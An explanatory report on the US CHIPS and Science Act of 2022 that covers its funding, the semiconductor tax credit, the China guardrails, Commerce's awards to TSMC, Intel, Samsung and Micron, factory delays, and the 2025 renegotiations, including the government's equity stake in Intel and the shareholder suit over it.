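# The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022: design, awards, implementation and economic assessments

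## What the law provides and what it demands, 2020 to 2023

The CHIPS and Science Act is a United States federal law that President Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2022. It subsidizes the construction of semiconductor factories in the United States and funds research into chipmaking. CHIPS stands for "Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors". Companies can receive awards that the US Department of Commerce (Commerce) negotiates with each applicant, and a tax credit that is calculated by formula and available for any qualifying factory. Both come with conditions, chiefly limits on what recipients may build in China.

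### Chips, fabs and the American share

A chip is a piece of silicon, usually smaller than a postage stamp, that can hold billions of tiny components that store, process or move data. Engineers design the circuit, and a fabrication plant, or fab, then builds transistors and other components onto silicon wafers in cleanrooms. The chips then often go to another plant to be tested and sealed in protective packages. A new fab can cost several billion dollars and take two to five years to bring into operation, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), the first audit of the programme by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

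The industry classifies chips by node, the generation of the manufacturing process used to make them. Leading-edge chips, made with the newest processes, are mostly memory chips and the logic chips that do the computing in phones and artificial intelligence systems. Mature-node chips are made with older processes, but carmakers, medical equipment firms and makers of weapons that stay in service for decades still buy them in large numbers. Current-generation chips fall between the two and go into many consumer products. Nodes are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes, and Congress used the 28-nanometre node to separate older chips from the rest.

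American companies lead the world in chip design, but most of the manufacturing happens elsewhere. The US share of world fabrication capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to an industry report whose figures nearly every official document on the law repeats. Much of the capacity added over those years was in Taiwan, South Korea and other East Asian economies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), so the falling share does not by itself mean that American fabs closed. GAO notes that in 2022 the United States made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale and only 3% of the two most common types of memory chip.

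### From two bills to one law

The act grew out of two bipartisan bills of 2020. In May, Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young introduced the Endless Frontier Act, which proposed much higher federal spending on research. In June, Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced the CHIPS for America Act, which dealt with chip factories. An announcement by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, partly explains the timing of the second bill. On 15 May, TSMC had announced a $12 billion chip factory in the United States, and State Department officials wanted a subsidy law that would draw its suppliers and rivals there too.

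Section 9902 of the annual defence act that became law in January 2021 authorised Commerce to support chip factories with grants, loans and loan guarantees, but Congress appropriated no money for the programme. Congress took another nineteen months to provide the money. The Senate passed a combined research and chips bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), by 68 votes to 32 on 8 June 2021, and some companies began hiring because of that vote alone. The House passed its own version in February 2022. Negotiators from the two chambers then settled on a narrower text, which the Senate attached to an unrelated House spending bill and passed by 64 to 33 on 27 July 2022. Seventeen Republicans voted for it, and Bernie Sanders was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote against. The House passed it the next day by 243 to 187, with 24 Republicans in favour and one Democrat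 voting "present".

Supporters had several motives, which called for different kinds of factory. A global chip shortage from 2020 through 2023 hit carmakers and medical equipment firms, both heavy users of mature-node chips. Dependence on Taiwan was mainly a problem for leading-edge chips. About three-quarters of the world's chips were made and packaged in Asia in 2022, and a war, an earthquake or a trade dispute in one place could have cut off supply. Rivalry with China came up throughout the debate, and some members of Congress wanted the chips used in weapons, many of them old designs, to be made in the United States. In *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (2026), Senator Cornyn described the aim as "to restore American leadership in the semiconductor manufacturing industry" and said the investment in Texas, his own state, had mattered most to him. Congress told Commerce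 to fill gaps in supply "across a diverse range of technology and process nodes" and left the balance between these aims to the officials who would make the awards.

### What Congress funded

News reports often give the size of the law as $280 billion. Congress appropriated less than a fifth of that, which is the part agencies can spend. Most of the rest is authorisation, which allows later Congresses to fund bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy up to stated levels if they choose to. The appropriation for chips came to $52.7 billion.

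| Purpose | Amount | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing incentives | $39 billion | Commerce |
| Research and development | $11 billion | Commerce |
| Defence microelectronics: research, fabrication, training | $2 billion | Department of Defense |
| Supply chain security with foreign governments | $0.5 billion | Department of State |
| Workforce training | $0.2 billion | National Science Foundation |

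This total excludes $1.5 billion for wireless network equipment, which is why some accounts give about $54 billion instead. It also excludes the tax credit, because the credit reduces revenue and needs no appropriation.

The $39 billion pays for factories that make chips, package them, or produce the materials and equipment that chipmakers need. A foreign company can receive an award if it spends the money on a facility in the United States. Congress released the money in yearly instalments, the last for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

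Commerce may use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion for loans and loan guarantees, which can support as much as $75 billion of lending. Because the government expects to get most of the money it lends back, the federal budget records only a loan's expected lifetime cost, which is the likely losses from default plus any interest subsidy, in today's money. Spread over $75 billion of lending, $6 billion covers an average cost of 8 cents per dollar lent, so a $5 billion loan at that average would use $400 million of the fund. Loans to riskier borrowers would use more. GAO counted $5.5 billion in loans by July 2025, far below the ceiling.

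### The investment tax credit

A company that builds a qualifying factory calculates its Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit by formula and claims it on its tax return, without going through a selection committee. If the credit exceeds the tax owed, the company can choose to have the government pay it the difference.

The credit is available only for facilities whose main purpose is making chips or chipmaking equipment. As Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, it covers tangible property that is integral to running the plant and that the owner can write off over time, including the building as well as the machines. Chip design and many of the materials that go into chips do not qualify, and the industry has been lobbying to have both included. Companies that the US government classes as foreign entities of concern, which include firms based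 in China, cannot claim the credit.

The credit has no cap, either for one company or in total, because of how Congress defined its base. Section 48D of the Internal Revenue Code defines a company's qualified investment for a year as the basis (roughly, the cost) of all qualifying property it places in service that year. Unlike Commerce's award money, which can run out, the credit grows with construction, and nobody in government decides how large it will be.

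In 2022, Congress set the tax credit's rate at 25% for property placed in service after the end of that year. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025, raised it to 35% for property placed in service after 31 December 2025. On $10 billion of qualifying spending, the credit is worth $2.5 billion at the old rate and $3.5 billion at the new one. A large project can qualify for both rates. If $4 billion of its property entered service in 2025 and $6 billion in 2026, the credit would be $1 billion plus $2.1 billion, or $3.1 billion.

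*Title 26, §48D* of the Internal Revenue Code also excludes from the credit any property whose construction begins after 31 December 2026. Property started by then qualifies even if the plant opens years later, so a company that broke ground on a fab in 2024, when it could count on only 25%, receives 35% on everything it brings into service there from 2026. The increase therefore went partly to projects that companies had already decided to build.

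Congress had not extended the deadline by late November 2026, though several members were trying to. The chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, called for an extension in August. One House bill would extend the credit through 2031 and add upstream materials. The Korean press article *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026) reported that Cornyn and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had introduced a bill on 19 November to extend the credit by five years, and that it had gone to the Finance Committee. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wanted a six-year extension. He argues that because choosing a site, getting permits and building take years, a long and certain credit should attract more new fabs than a higher rate that is about to lapse.

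The trade association SEMI (2026), whose members would collect the credit, warns that letting it expire would threaten billions of dollars in planned investment. That warning can apply only to projects that have not yet started. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the credit a subsidy for data centres and urges Congress to let it expire on schedule. The two positions rest on different guesses about what chipmakers would do without the credit. Because demand from AI has been so strong, some of these fabs would probably be built without it, but the number of projects announced cannot confirm this.

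### Guardrails on China and other countries of concern

Congress attached conditions, usually called guardrails, so that American subsidies would not free up money for a recipient's factories in China. They apply to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which are named in existing defence law, and to any other country that Commerce adds. *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (Federal Register, 2023), the final rule that Commerce issued that September, sets out the details.

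For ten years from the date of its award, a recipient may not take part in a significant transaction that materially expands chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. The ban also covers companies in the same corporate group, generally those linked by 80% ownership. How it applies to an existing plant depends on what the plant makes.

Commerce measures a fab's capacity in wafers started per year. If a recipient has a factory in China that can start 100,000 wafers a year and makes advanced chips, new cleanroom space or a new production line may add no more than 5%, or 5,000 wafers, over the life of the agreement. If the factory makes older chips, which the rule calls legacy semiconductors, the company may add less than 10%. At 10%, the factory no longer counts as an existing facility, and it may expand further only if it makes legacy chips and at least 85% of its output, by value, goes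 into final products used in China. A new legacy fab must meet the same 85% test, and the recipient may not build a new fab for advanced chips there.

Logic chips count as "legacy" if they belong to the 28-nanometre generation or older. DRAM, the working memory of computers, is legacy if its half-pitch (a measure of circuit spacing) is above 18 nanometres. NAND flash, which holds data when the power is off, is legacy if it has fewer than 128 layers. Chips that Commerce lists as critical to national security, including radiation-hardened chips and those for quantum computers, never count as legacy, however old the process used to make them.

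Chipmakers objected to these numbers in the consultation. Several said that the 5% threshold would in effect freeze a plant for a decade, and some asked Commerce to raise the 10% limit to 15% or 25%. Others argued that 85% was far too strict because "predominantly" serving a market ordinarily means more than half of sales. They also said that a chipmaker often cannot tell where its chips end up, since distributors resell them several times. Commerce kept all three percentages and told companies to develop the tracking they lacked. It feared that a looser test would let subsidised firms add to a glut of cheap older chips, which could undercut the American fabs that the law was funding.

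The companies did win one substantive concession. The draft rule counted new equipment as expansion, but the final rule counts only new cleanrooms, production lines and other physical space. A recipient can therefore replace tools in an existing cleanroom, within the limits of US export controls, without triggering the ban. Commerce also accidentally left a gap, because its definition of expansion mentioned only existing facilities and could be read as allowing entirely new ones. It fixed this in December 2023 with an amendment published in the Federal Register, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding; Revised Definition of "Material Expansion"* (2023).

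Another guardrail bars a recipient, during the term of its award, from knowingly conducting joint research with a foreign entity of concern, or licensing technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. Commerce exempted work on international standards, research within a single corporate group, and patent licences, since patents are already public. Projects already under way may continue if the company lists them in its agreement, although Commerce can require the company to end them as a condition of the award.

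The statute requires Commerce to recover the whole award from a company that breaks the research ban. If a company breaks the expansion ban, Commerce may recover the whole award or accept an agreement that reduces the security risk. Recipients must report planned expansions in advance, even those they believe to be exempt. The tax credit carries its own expansion ban under a parallel Treasury rule, and a company that breaks it must repay credits. That ban lasts ten years from the date the property enters service, which for most fabs is well after the date of the award, so a company that takes both kinds of support can be bound for more than a decade. Commerce estimated in its rule that the limits would probably affect fewer than ten firms. Officials expected few if any breaches because companies would not want to lose the award or damage their reputations.

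### Share buybacks

The last set of limits concerns payments to shareholders. Companies can return cash to investors by buying back their own shares, and critics of the bill feared that they would use the subsidies to do so. Congress barred recipients from spending award money on buybacks or dividends. This limit is weak on its own because a company can put the subsidy into the fab and use the cash it saves to buy shares. Commerce sought to discourage buybacks more broadly when it opened applications in February 2023. It asked each applicant for its buyback plans over the next five years and said that it would favour those that promised to limit them.

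A $500 million buyback by GlobalFoundries, an American maker of mature-node chips, drew a complaint on these grounds. The buyback equals almost a third of the roughly $1.6 billion in direct funding that Commerce had awarded the company. The statute alone would forbid the purchase only if award money paid for it, so the complaint depends on what GlobalFoundries promised in its agreement with Commerce.

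## Awards to chipmakers and the state of their factories, 2023 to 2026

Each recipient made its promises in a separately negotiated contract with Commerce. Commerce signed most of these contracts in the last ten weeks of the Biden administration, nearly two years after it opened applications. By then several companies had changed their building schedules.

### From application to contract

Commerce opened applications on 28 February 2023. Companies first filed a statement of interest, a short outline that helped the CHIPS Program Office, which runs the awards, gauge demand and plan its staffing. They could then submit a pre-application for feedback or go straight to a full application. By the 18 June 2024 deadline, the office had received 692 statements, 167 pre-applications and 92 full applications, according to *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, a June 2025 status report by the department's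 inspector general. Commerce officials gave GAO a figure of 103 applications.

If a full application passed review, Commerce and the company signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, a non-binding outline of the amount and form of the award. Officials then checked the company's claims, looked for risks and judged how far those risks could be reduced. They visited sites, interviewed potential customers and sometimes hired consultants on subjects such as construction and tax. The two sides negotiated a final contract only after these checks.

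Commerce signed its first preliminary memorandum, with the defence company BAE Systems, in December 2023 and announced its first final award, to Polar Semiconductor of Minnesota, in September 2024. It announced the other 18 of the first 19 awards between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, after Donald Trump won the presidential election and before he took office. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 12 companies that had preliminary terms but no final award. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had received awards by mid-July. The largest of the remaining proposed awards was $750 million for Wolfspeed, which makes silicon-carbide chips for power equipment.

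### How Commerce chose projects and set amounts

Commerce judged applications on six criteria: economic and national security, commercial viability, financial strength, technical readiness, workforce plans, and wider benefits such as community investment. It gave the most weight to security. Officials asked, for example, whether a project would make a type of chip that came mainly from Asia, and whether the armed forces needed that type of chip.

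To set an award, officials estimated how much profit a project would make without one, and how much more the company would need before it invested its own money. They then subtracted the tax credit and any state or local support from that gap. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion, but its expected profits would justify spending only $6 billion. A 25% tax credit covers $2.5 billion of the $4 billion gap and the state covers $0.5 billion, leaving Commerce to offer $1 billion, or 10% of the cost. Congress raised the credit to 35% after Commerce had signed these contracts. In this example the higher rate would have closed the gap without an award, but by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly reduced or cancelled.

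Commerce's rough limits were 5% to 15% of a project's capital cost for direct funding, and 35% for direct funding and loans combined. GAO found that awards, including loans, ranged from 4.6% to 38.8% of expected cost, with a median of 14.2%. The project at the top of that range could not claim the tax credit and had possible national security benefits. Any award above $3 billion for a single project required extra steps, including a report to Congress.

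The Department of Commerce (2023) promised to commit only the minimum federal money that each project needed. Applicants needed an offer of state or local incentives to be eligible, and the department asked how they would make the most of those incentives. The law required contractors to pay construction workers on funded projects at least the prevailing local wage. Companies that asked for more than $150 million had to submit a childcare plan for both factory and construction workers.

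Applicants had to explain how they would recruit and train staff. Of the first 19 recipients, 13 won a combined $296 million for training and related work. By April 2026 Commerce had paid out only $11.2 million of this money, to four companies. It had also renegotiated workforce terms with nine recipients, and the changes included dropping childcare requirements.

Because the size of an award depended on expected profit, an applicant could seek a larger award by forecasting a lower profit. Commerce tried to discourage this with upside sharing, under which a company pays the government part of any profit above an agreed threshold. It generally required upside sharing for projects that received more than $150 million, and had agreed terms for 27 of 40 projects by July 2025. The first threshold ranged from about $3 million to $29.2 billion, with a median of $7.7 billion, and the government's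 share ranged from 2% to 31%, with a median of 22%. With the median threshold and share, a project that made a profit of $8.7 billion would owe the government $220 million.

Commerce had set the thresholds well above projected profits, so it did not expect to collect much. A company would owe money only if it had greatly underestimated its profits. One that understated them by less could have received a bigger award and still owe nothing.

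### Milestones and their three dates

A company pays for construction itself and claims award money as it completes milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. The first 40 projects had 161 milestones, with dates from November 2024 to October 2033.

GAO describes three important dates in its second audit of the programme, published in August 2026. The anticipated date is when the company expects to finish a milestone, and there is no penalty for missing it. The due date is the last day the company can complete the milestone and still earn the payment. The clawback date applies to the whole project. If the company has not finished the project by then, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid.

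Suppose a contract pays $200 million for installing equipment, with an anticipated date of June 2027 and a due date of June 2028. A company that finishes in December 2027 is six months behind its plan and still receives the full amount. If it finishes in August 2028, it loses the $200 million.

### The four largest awards

Four companies received more than four-fifths of the direct funding that Commerce had awarded by January 2025. All of them make leading-edge chips.

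| Company | Main sites | Main products | Award | Planned investment | Award as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona | Leading-edge logic | $6.6 billion, plus $5 billion in loans | More than $65 billion | About 10%, or 18% with loans |
| Intel | Arizona, Ohio, Oregon, New Mexico | Leading-edge logic; packaging in New Mexico | $7.865 billion | Nearly $90 billion by 2030 | About 9% |
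| Samsung | Taylor and Austin, Texas | Leading-edge logic in Taylor | $4.745 billion | $37 billion | 12.8% |
| Micron | Clay, New York; Boise, Idaho | Leading-edge memory | $6.165 billion at first | About $125 billion over two decades | About 5% |

The investment figures are the companies' plans when they signed, and they cover different periods. Micron's award looks small as a share of its planned investment because the plan runs for twenty years. The award is about 12% of the roughly $50 billion that Micron then intended to spend by 2030, which is close to Samsung's share.

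Intel's total covers four states. NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards* lists $3.94 billion for Arizona, $1.86 billion for research and development fabs in Oregon, $1.5 billion for Ohio and $500 million for packaging in New Mexico. Intel also won up to $3 billion from the Secure Enclave, a separate programme for military chips that Congress funded out of the same $39 billion.

Samsung's final award was about a quarter smaller than the $6.4 billion in its preliminary terms of April 2024. By the time the award was final, Samsung had cut its planned investment from more than $40 billion to $37 billion and dropped an advanced packaging plant in Taylor. Commerce attributed the smaller award to market conditions and the narrower scope of the investment. The award fell by a larger proportion than the investment, so the smaller plan probably accounts for only part of the cut.

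### Where the factories stand

TSMC has made the most progress. Its first Phoenix fab has been mass-producing chips since late 2024 on N4, a 4-nanometre-class process. The City of Phoenix says the fab's yields (the share of chips that work) are comparable to those of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Commerce certified the project as complete in June 2025, the first such certification in the programme. TSMC had started building the fab before Congress passed the act, and N4 is now two generations behind the 2-nanometre process the company uses in Taiwan.

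TSMC finished the structure of its second Phoenix fab in 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that equipment would start arriving in the last quarter of the year. In January 2026, the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, said production there would begin in the second half of 2027 instead of 2028 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). TSMC (2022) had originally promised 3-nanometre chips from the fab in 2026, so the new date is still later than first planned. A third fab, for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips, should reach volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date.

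Intel opened Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, in October 2025 to make processors on 18A, its newest production process. In October 2026 it began installing equipment in the neighbouring Fab 62, which it expects to reach mass production by late 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*).

The Ohio site is much further behind. Intel planned to deliver chips from there in 2025. It now expects to finish building the first fab in 2030 and start operations in 2030 or 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*. A second Ohio fab should be finished by 2031.

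Samsung announced its Taylor fab in November 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. It delayed the start to 2025, and by April 2024 expected to start in 2026. In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, which gave the Taylor site a large customer. Samsung's older plant in Austin was making less advanced chips before the award.

Micron started work in Clay in January 2026 and expects to open the first fab there in the third quarter of 2030, about two years later than planned. In December 2025, it expected its new fab in Boise to produce its first wafers in mid-2027. Until then, Micron's volume production in the United States comes from an existing memory plant in Manassas, Virginia. Commerce added $275 million to Micron's award for that plant in June 2025.

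### Why the schedules moved

Two of the early delays came while companies were waiting for their awards. In December 2023, Samsung postponed full production in Taylor, and industry media reported that it was pressing the government to release money faster. A month later, TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab by at least a year and cited uncertainty about federal funding as one reason. Both companies were still negotiating with Commerce and had an interest in making slow awards look harmful, but Commerce had signed only one or two preliminary agreements by then, nearly a year after it opened applications. Slow awards are a weaker explanation for the later delays. Intel announced its four-year postponement in Ohio three months after signing its final contract, and Micron announced the new date for New York eleven months after signing.

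Labour shortages had a clearer effect on TSMC's first fab. In July 2023 the company announced that production would slip from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled in installing chipmaking equipment. Local construction unions resisted its plan to bring in workers from Taiwan. In December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement in which TSMC backed a training programme and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. Volume production began in late 2024, so the delay was shorter than TSMC had expected.

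The county government responsible for permits at Micron's New York site also blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Micron told local media that it had based the new dates on how long fabs elsewhere had taken, including TSMC's. GAO found that one recipient, which it did not name, had delayed two projects by two years so that it could add a third elsewhere that would start producing sooner. The details fit Micron. In January 2025 Commerce OIG listed $4.6 billion for two fabs in Clay, but by July GAO listed $3.4 billion for Clay and $1.2 billion for a second fab in Boise. If the company was Micron, it delayed the New York fabs partly to build first in Boise, where it could produce memory chips sooner.

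Demand best explains why TSMC and Intel moved in opposite directions. They signed their final contracts eleven days apart and were both building in Arizona, so neither the timing of the awards nor the local labour market can explain much of the difference. TSMC executives said they had brought the second fab forward because American customers wanted more AI chips sooner. Intel attributed the Ohio delay to its business needs and market demand, and in July 2025 it warned that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

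Intel has since cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity, James (2026) reported in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. Even so, Vugrincic (2026), in *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*, found in August that the company was still adjusting the Ohio timetable to demand. Because a fab takes years to build and equip, a company that slows construction when orders are weak cannot quickly add capacity when demand recovers.

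Environmental review affected fewer sites. Federal agencies must normally study a project's environmental effects before funding it, and chipmakers feared that an award would trigger a long review. In October 2024 President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted certain CHIPS-funded projects from this requirement. The exemption covers Commerce's funding decisions but not other agencies' permits, and Micron still needed a review because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands in Clay. Micron reportedly delayed construction after federal officials commented on its plans to limit the damage, and opponents sued in January 2026.

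The law also came too late to prevent the delays that TSMC and Samsung announced in 2023 and early 2024, which the companies attributed to other causes. It could not settle local disputes either. Amkor, which packages chips, moved its planned plant to another site in Peoria, Arizona, partly because residents feared that industrial chemicals would reach their water, according to one media report. The city attributed the move to market demand and a larger project. The plant's expected start slipped from 2027 to 2028 at about the same time.

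### Payments by April 2026

By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the $31.2 billion in direct funding it had awarded. Intel received $7.865 billion of this. An August 2025 amendment to Intel's contract removed its unfinished milestones and released $5.7 billion. Total payments had been $6 billion in July 2025, so payments to all other recipients grew by only about $1.4 billion over the next nine months.

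GAO excluded Intel when it assessed progress on the remaining milestones. Eleven other companies had received payments for completing 24 milestones. They had completed about half of these by the anticipated date and all by the due date, where the contracts set one. Another 125 milestones were still in progress. Nine of these had passed their anticipated date, and none had reached its due date. These results partly reflect later changes to the contracts, because Commerce had agreed to move all three kinds of date for the two projects that one company delayed by two years.

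Some news sites have since reported a milestone payment for Intel's Ohio fab. *CHIPS Act Funding Hits $1.5B Intel Ohio Milestone* (Mills, 2026), for example, reported that Intel received $1.5 billion in May 2026 for completing the basement level. But GAO found that Intel had no milestones left to complete and had already received its full $7.865 billion by April, including the $1.5 billion for Ohio.

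## Renegotiated awards, the Intel stake and the cancelled research programme, 2025 to 2026

The amendment that released Intel's money was the largest of the Trump administration's many changes to the programme. President Trump had first wanted to end it. On 4 March 2025 he told Congress that companies "don't spend" their awards on factories, and asked it to repeal the law and use the remaining money to reduce the national debt. He preferred tariffs, which make imported chips more expensive and so give companies a reason to build in the United States without a grant, although chip buyers pay more in the meantime.

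Congress left the law in place and, four months later, raised the tax credit. The awards changed through negotiation. On 31 March 2025, Trump created the US Investment Accelerator, an office within Commerce, to run the programme and strike "better CHIPS Act deals" than the Biden administration had, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The 4% test

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee that federal funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate than the shares in some existing contracts. Only two of the first 40 projects had direct funding of 5% or less of their expected capital cost.

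A company could meet the test by accepting a smaller grant or promising a larger investment. TSMC and Micron both promised larger investments. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was about 10% of its original $65 billion plan, and fell to 4% when the company raised the plan to $165 billion in March 2025. Micron raised its American plans to about $200 billion in June 2025, and Commerce gave it another $275 million, bringing its award to $6.44 billion, or 3.2% of the new total. Without the roughly $50 billion Micron planned for research, the share is 4.3%.

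The government saved nothing on either grant. Both pledges run for many years, and a company can slow or shrink its plans if demand weakens. Lutnick's test also leaves out the tax credit, which makes it a poor guide to the total public cost. If all of TSMC's additional $100 billion qualified at the 35% rate, the credit would cost $35 billion, more than five times the company's grant.

It is also unclear how much of the new investment resulted from the 4% standard. TSMC announced its increase three months before Lutnick described the standard, and demand for AI chips gave both companies a commercial reason to expand. By July 2026 no other recipient had publicly raised its planned investment. Samsung's grant was still 12.8% of its $37 billion plan, and Samsung would have to raise its planned investment to about $119 billion to reach 4% without giving up any of the grant.

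### Fourteen amended contracts

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce amended its contracts with 14 companies, according to GAO. Many of the changes were administrative. For example, new workforce terms gave nine companies more freedom to move training money between activities and clarified when they had to report. Another company moved its project to a different plot in the same state. Two companies changed milestone dates, but only one of them delayed the completion of its projects.

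Other amendments changed what the government could expect in return. Commerce dropped upside sharing for two projects and recalculated it for a third. One company gave Commerce a warrant, which is the right to buy shares later at a price set in advance. GAO did not name the company because the terms are confidential. Intel gave Commerce both shares and a warrant.

### What Intel and the government exchanged

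By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of its $7.865 billion award. The administration had put the rest on hold in March to renegotiate it, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Intel was also due about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, the programme for military chips. On 22 August the company and Commerce signed an agreement that covered both sums.

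Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that American companies must file after major events, describes an exchange in two parts. Commerce would pay the remaining $5.695 billion of the factory award at once, and Intel would issue 274.6 million shares at an effective price of $20.74 each. Intel would also place 158.7 million shares in escrow, and Commerce would receive one of them for every $20 it paid of the $3.175 billion due under Secure Enclave. Together the two parts total 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for about $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 per share.

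Intel took on most of the risk that Secure Enclave money might not arrive. If payments fall short for any reason, Commerce still gets half of the shares left in escrow, and Intel cancels the other half. A $1 billion shortfall would leave 50 million shares in escrow, and the government would receive 25 million of them without paying for them.

Commerce also received a five-year warrant for up to 240.5 million more shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which runs its fabs and makes chips for outside customers, falls below 51%. At Intel's closing price of $63.06 on 3 December 2026, the government would gain about $43 a share, or $10.4 billion in total, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. Intel's chief financial officer described the arrangement as a deterrent to selling the factories, and that deterrent grows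 stronger as the share price rises.

The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information. It must vote as the board recommends, with exceptions such as proposals that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. It could not sell any shares for the first year. Since late August 2026 it has been able to sell those it holds outright, but only through offerings that banks market to a wide range of investors.

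When the deal closed on 27 August 2025, Commerce also released Intel from much of its original contract. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing lists the removed terms as the project milestones, upside sharing, and workforce promises beyond those the law requires. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and on that basis Commerce treated all six of its projects as complete. The guardrails on China and the ban on using award money for dividends or share buybacks remained.

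### What the stake is worth

GAO valued the government's shares at $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, when Intel closed at $102.99. In late October the stock had its worst day since 1974. The 433.3 million shares were worth $27.3 billion at the 3 December closing price reported in International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026). The price fell another 5% by midday on 4 December.

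These totals include the escrowed shares, which Commerce receives only as it makes Secure Enclave payments. The 274.6 million shares that Intel issued outright were worth $17.3 billion on 3 December, still about three times the $5.7 billion that Commerce released for them.

How much of this is profit depends on what the government paid. Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment, while Trump said the United States had paid nothing for shares that he valued at about $11 billion. Trump's description is fair in that the deal used money the government had already awarded. But the government gave up its right to withhold the factory money if Intel missed its milestones. Intel had pushed its first Ohio fab back to 2030 or later, so some of the payments might never have come due under the old contract.

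### The shareholder lawsuit

In March 2026, Intel shareholder Richard Paisner filed a derivative action, a suit on the company's behalf, against Lutnick, Commerce and Intel's directors. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, argues that no law allows the government to acquire Intel's stock and that the contract is therefore void.

Paisner filed the case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. Commerce moved it to federal court on 10 April, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). On 21 May, Intel and Commerce asked the judge, Richard Andrews, to dismiss it, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026).

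In November 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on newly unredacted documents from the case, including Intel's notes of a call with David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's findings. In early August 2025 Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August, and Trump later said he had asked for 10% of the company at that meeting. About a week later Shapiro made Intel an offer on similar terms.

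On a follow-up call, Shapiro told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse, but said a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested they consider the value of the administration's support, including with customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive in their current form. The directors approved the deal two days later.

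Paisner says the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. That was a gain for a company that needed cash. But the government's main demand was a stake in Intel, and the 9.9% it got was almost exactly what Trump had asked for.

Pressure on the board and the legality of the purchase are separate issues. The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly permits the arrangement. When it signed the deal, however, Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch might later find all or part of it unauthorised or void. Judge Andrews is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

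### Equity in later awards

Intel was the first large recipient to give the government shares. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. When setting the size of new awards, Commerce then began to consider how much equity an applicant would offer. By July 2026 it had agreed to take equity in at least six more companies.

| Company | Purpose of the award | Commerce funding | What Commerce receives |
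|---|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | Mining and processing in Texas; metals and magnets in Oklahoma and South Carolina | $277 million, plus a $1.3 billion loan | Shares worth $277 million; warrants worth about $302 million |
| Crucible Metals | Metal refinery in Tennessee | $210 million | Equity from affiliates, amount confidential |
| Vulcan Elements | Magnet factory in North Carolina | $50 million | Equity, amount confidential |
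| SandboxAQ | Use of AI to find new chipmaking materials | $500 million | Equity |
| I-Pulse | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments | $250 million | Equity |
| xLight | New light source for printing very fine circuits | $150 million | Equity |

The first three companies received money from the $39 billion manufacturing fund. They produce metals and magnets, which Commerce supports as part of the semiconductor supply chain. GAO mentions no equity from Bosch or Powerex, the two chip companies that received awards in the same period.

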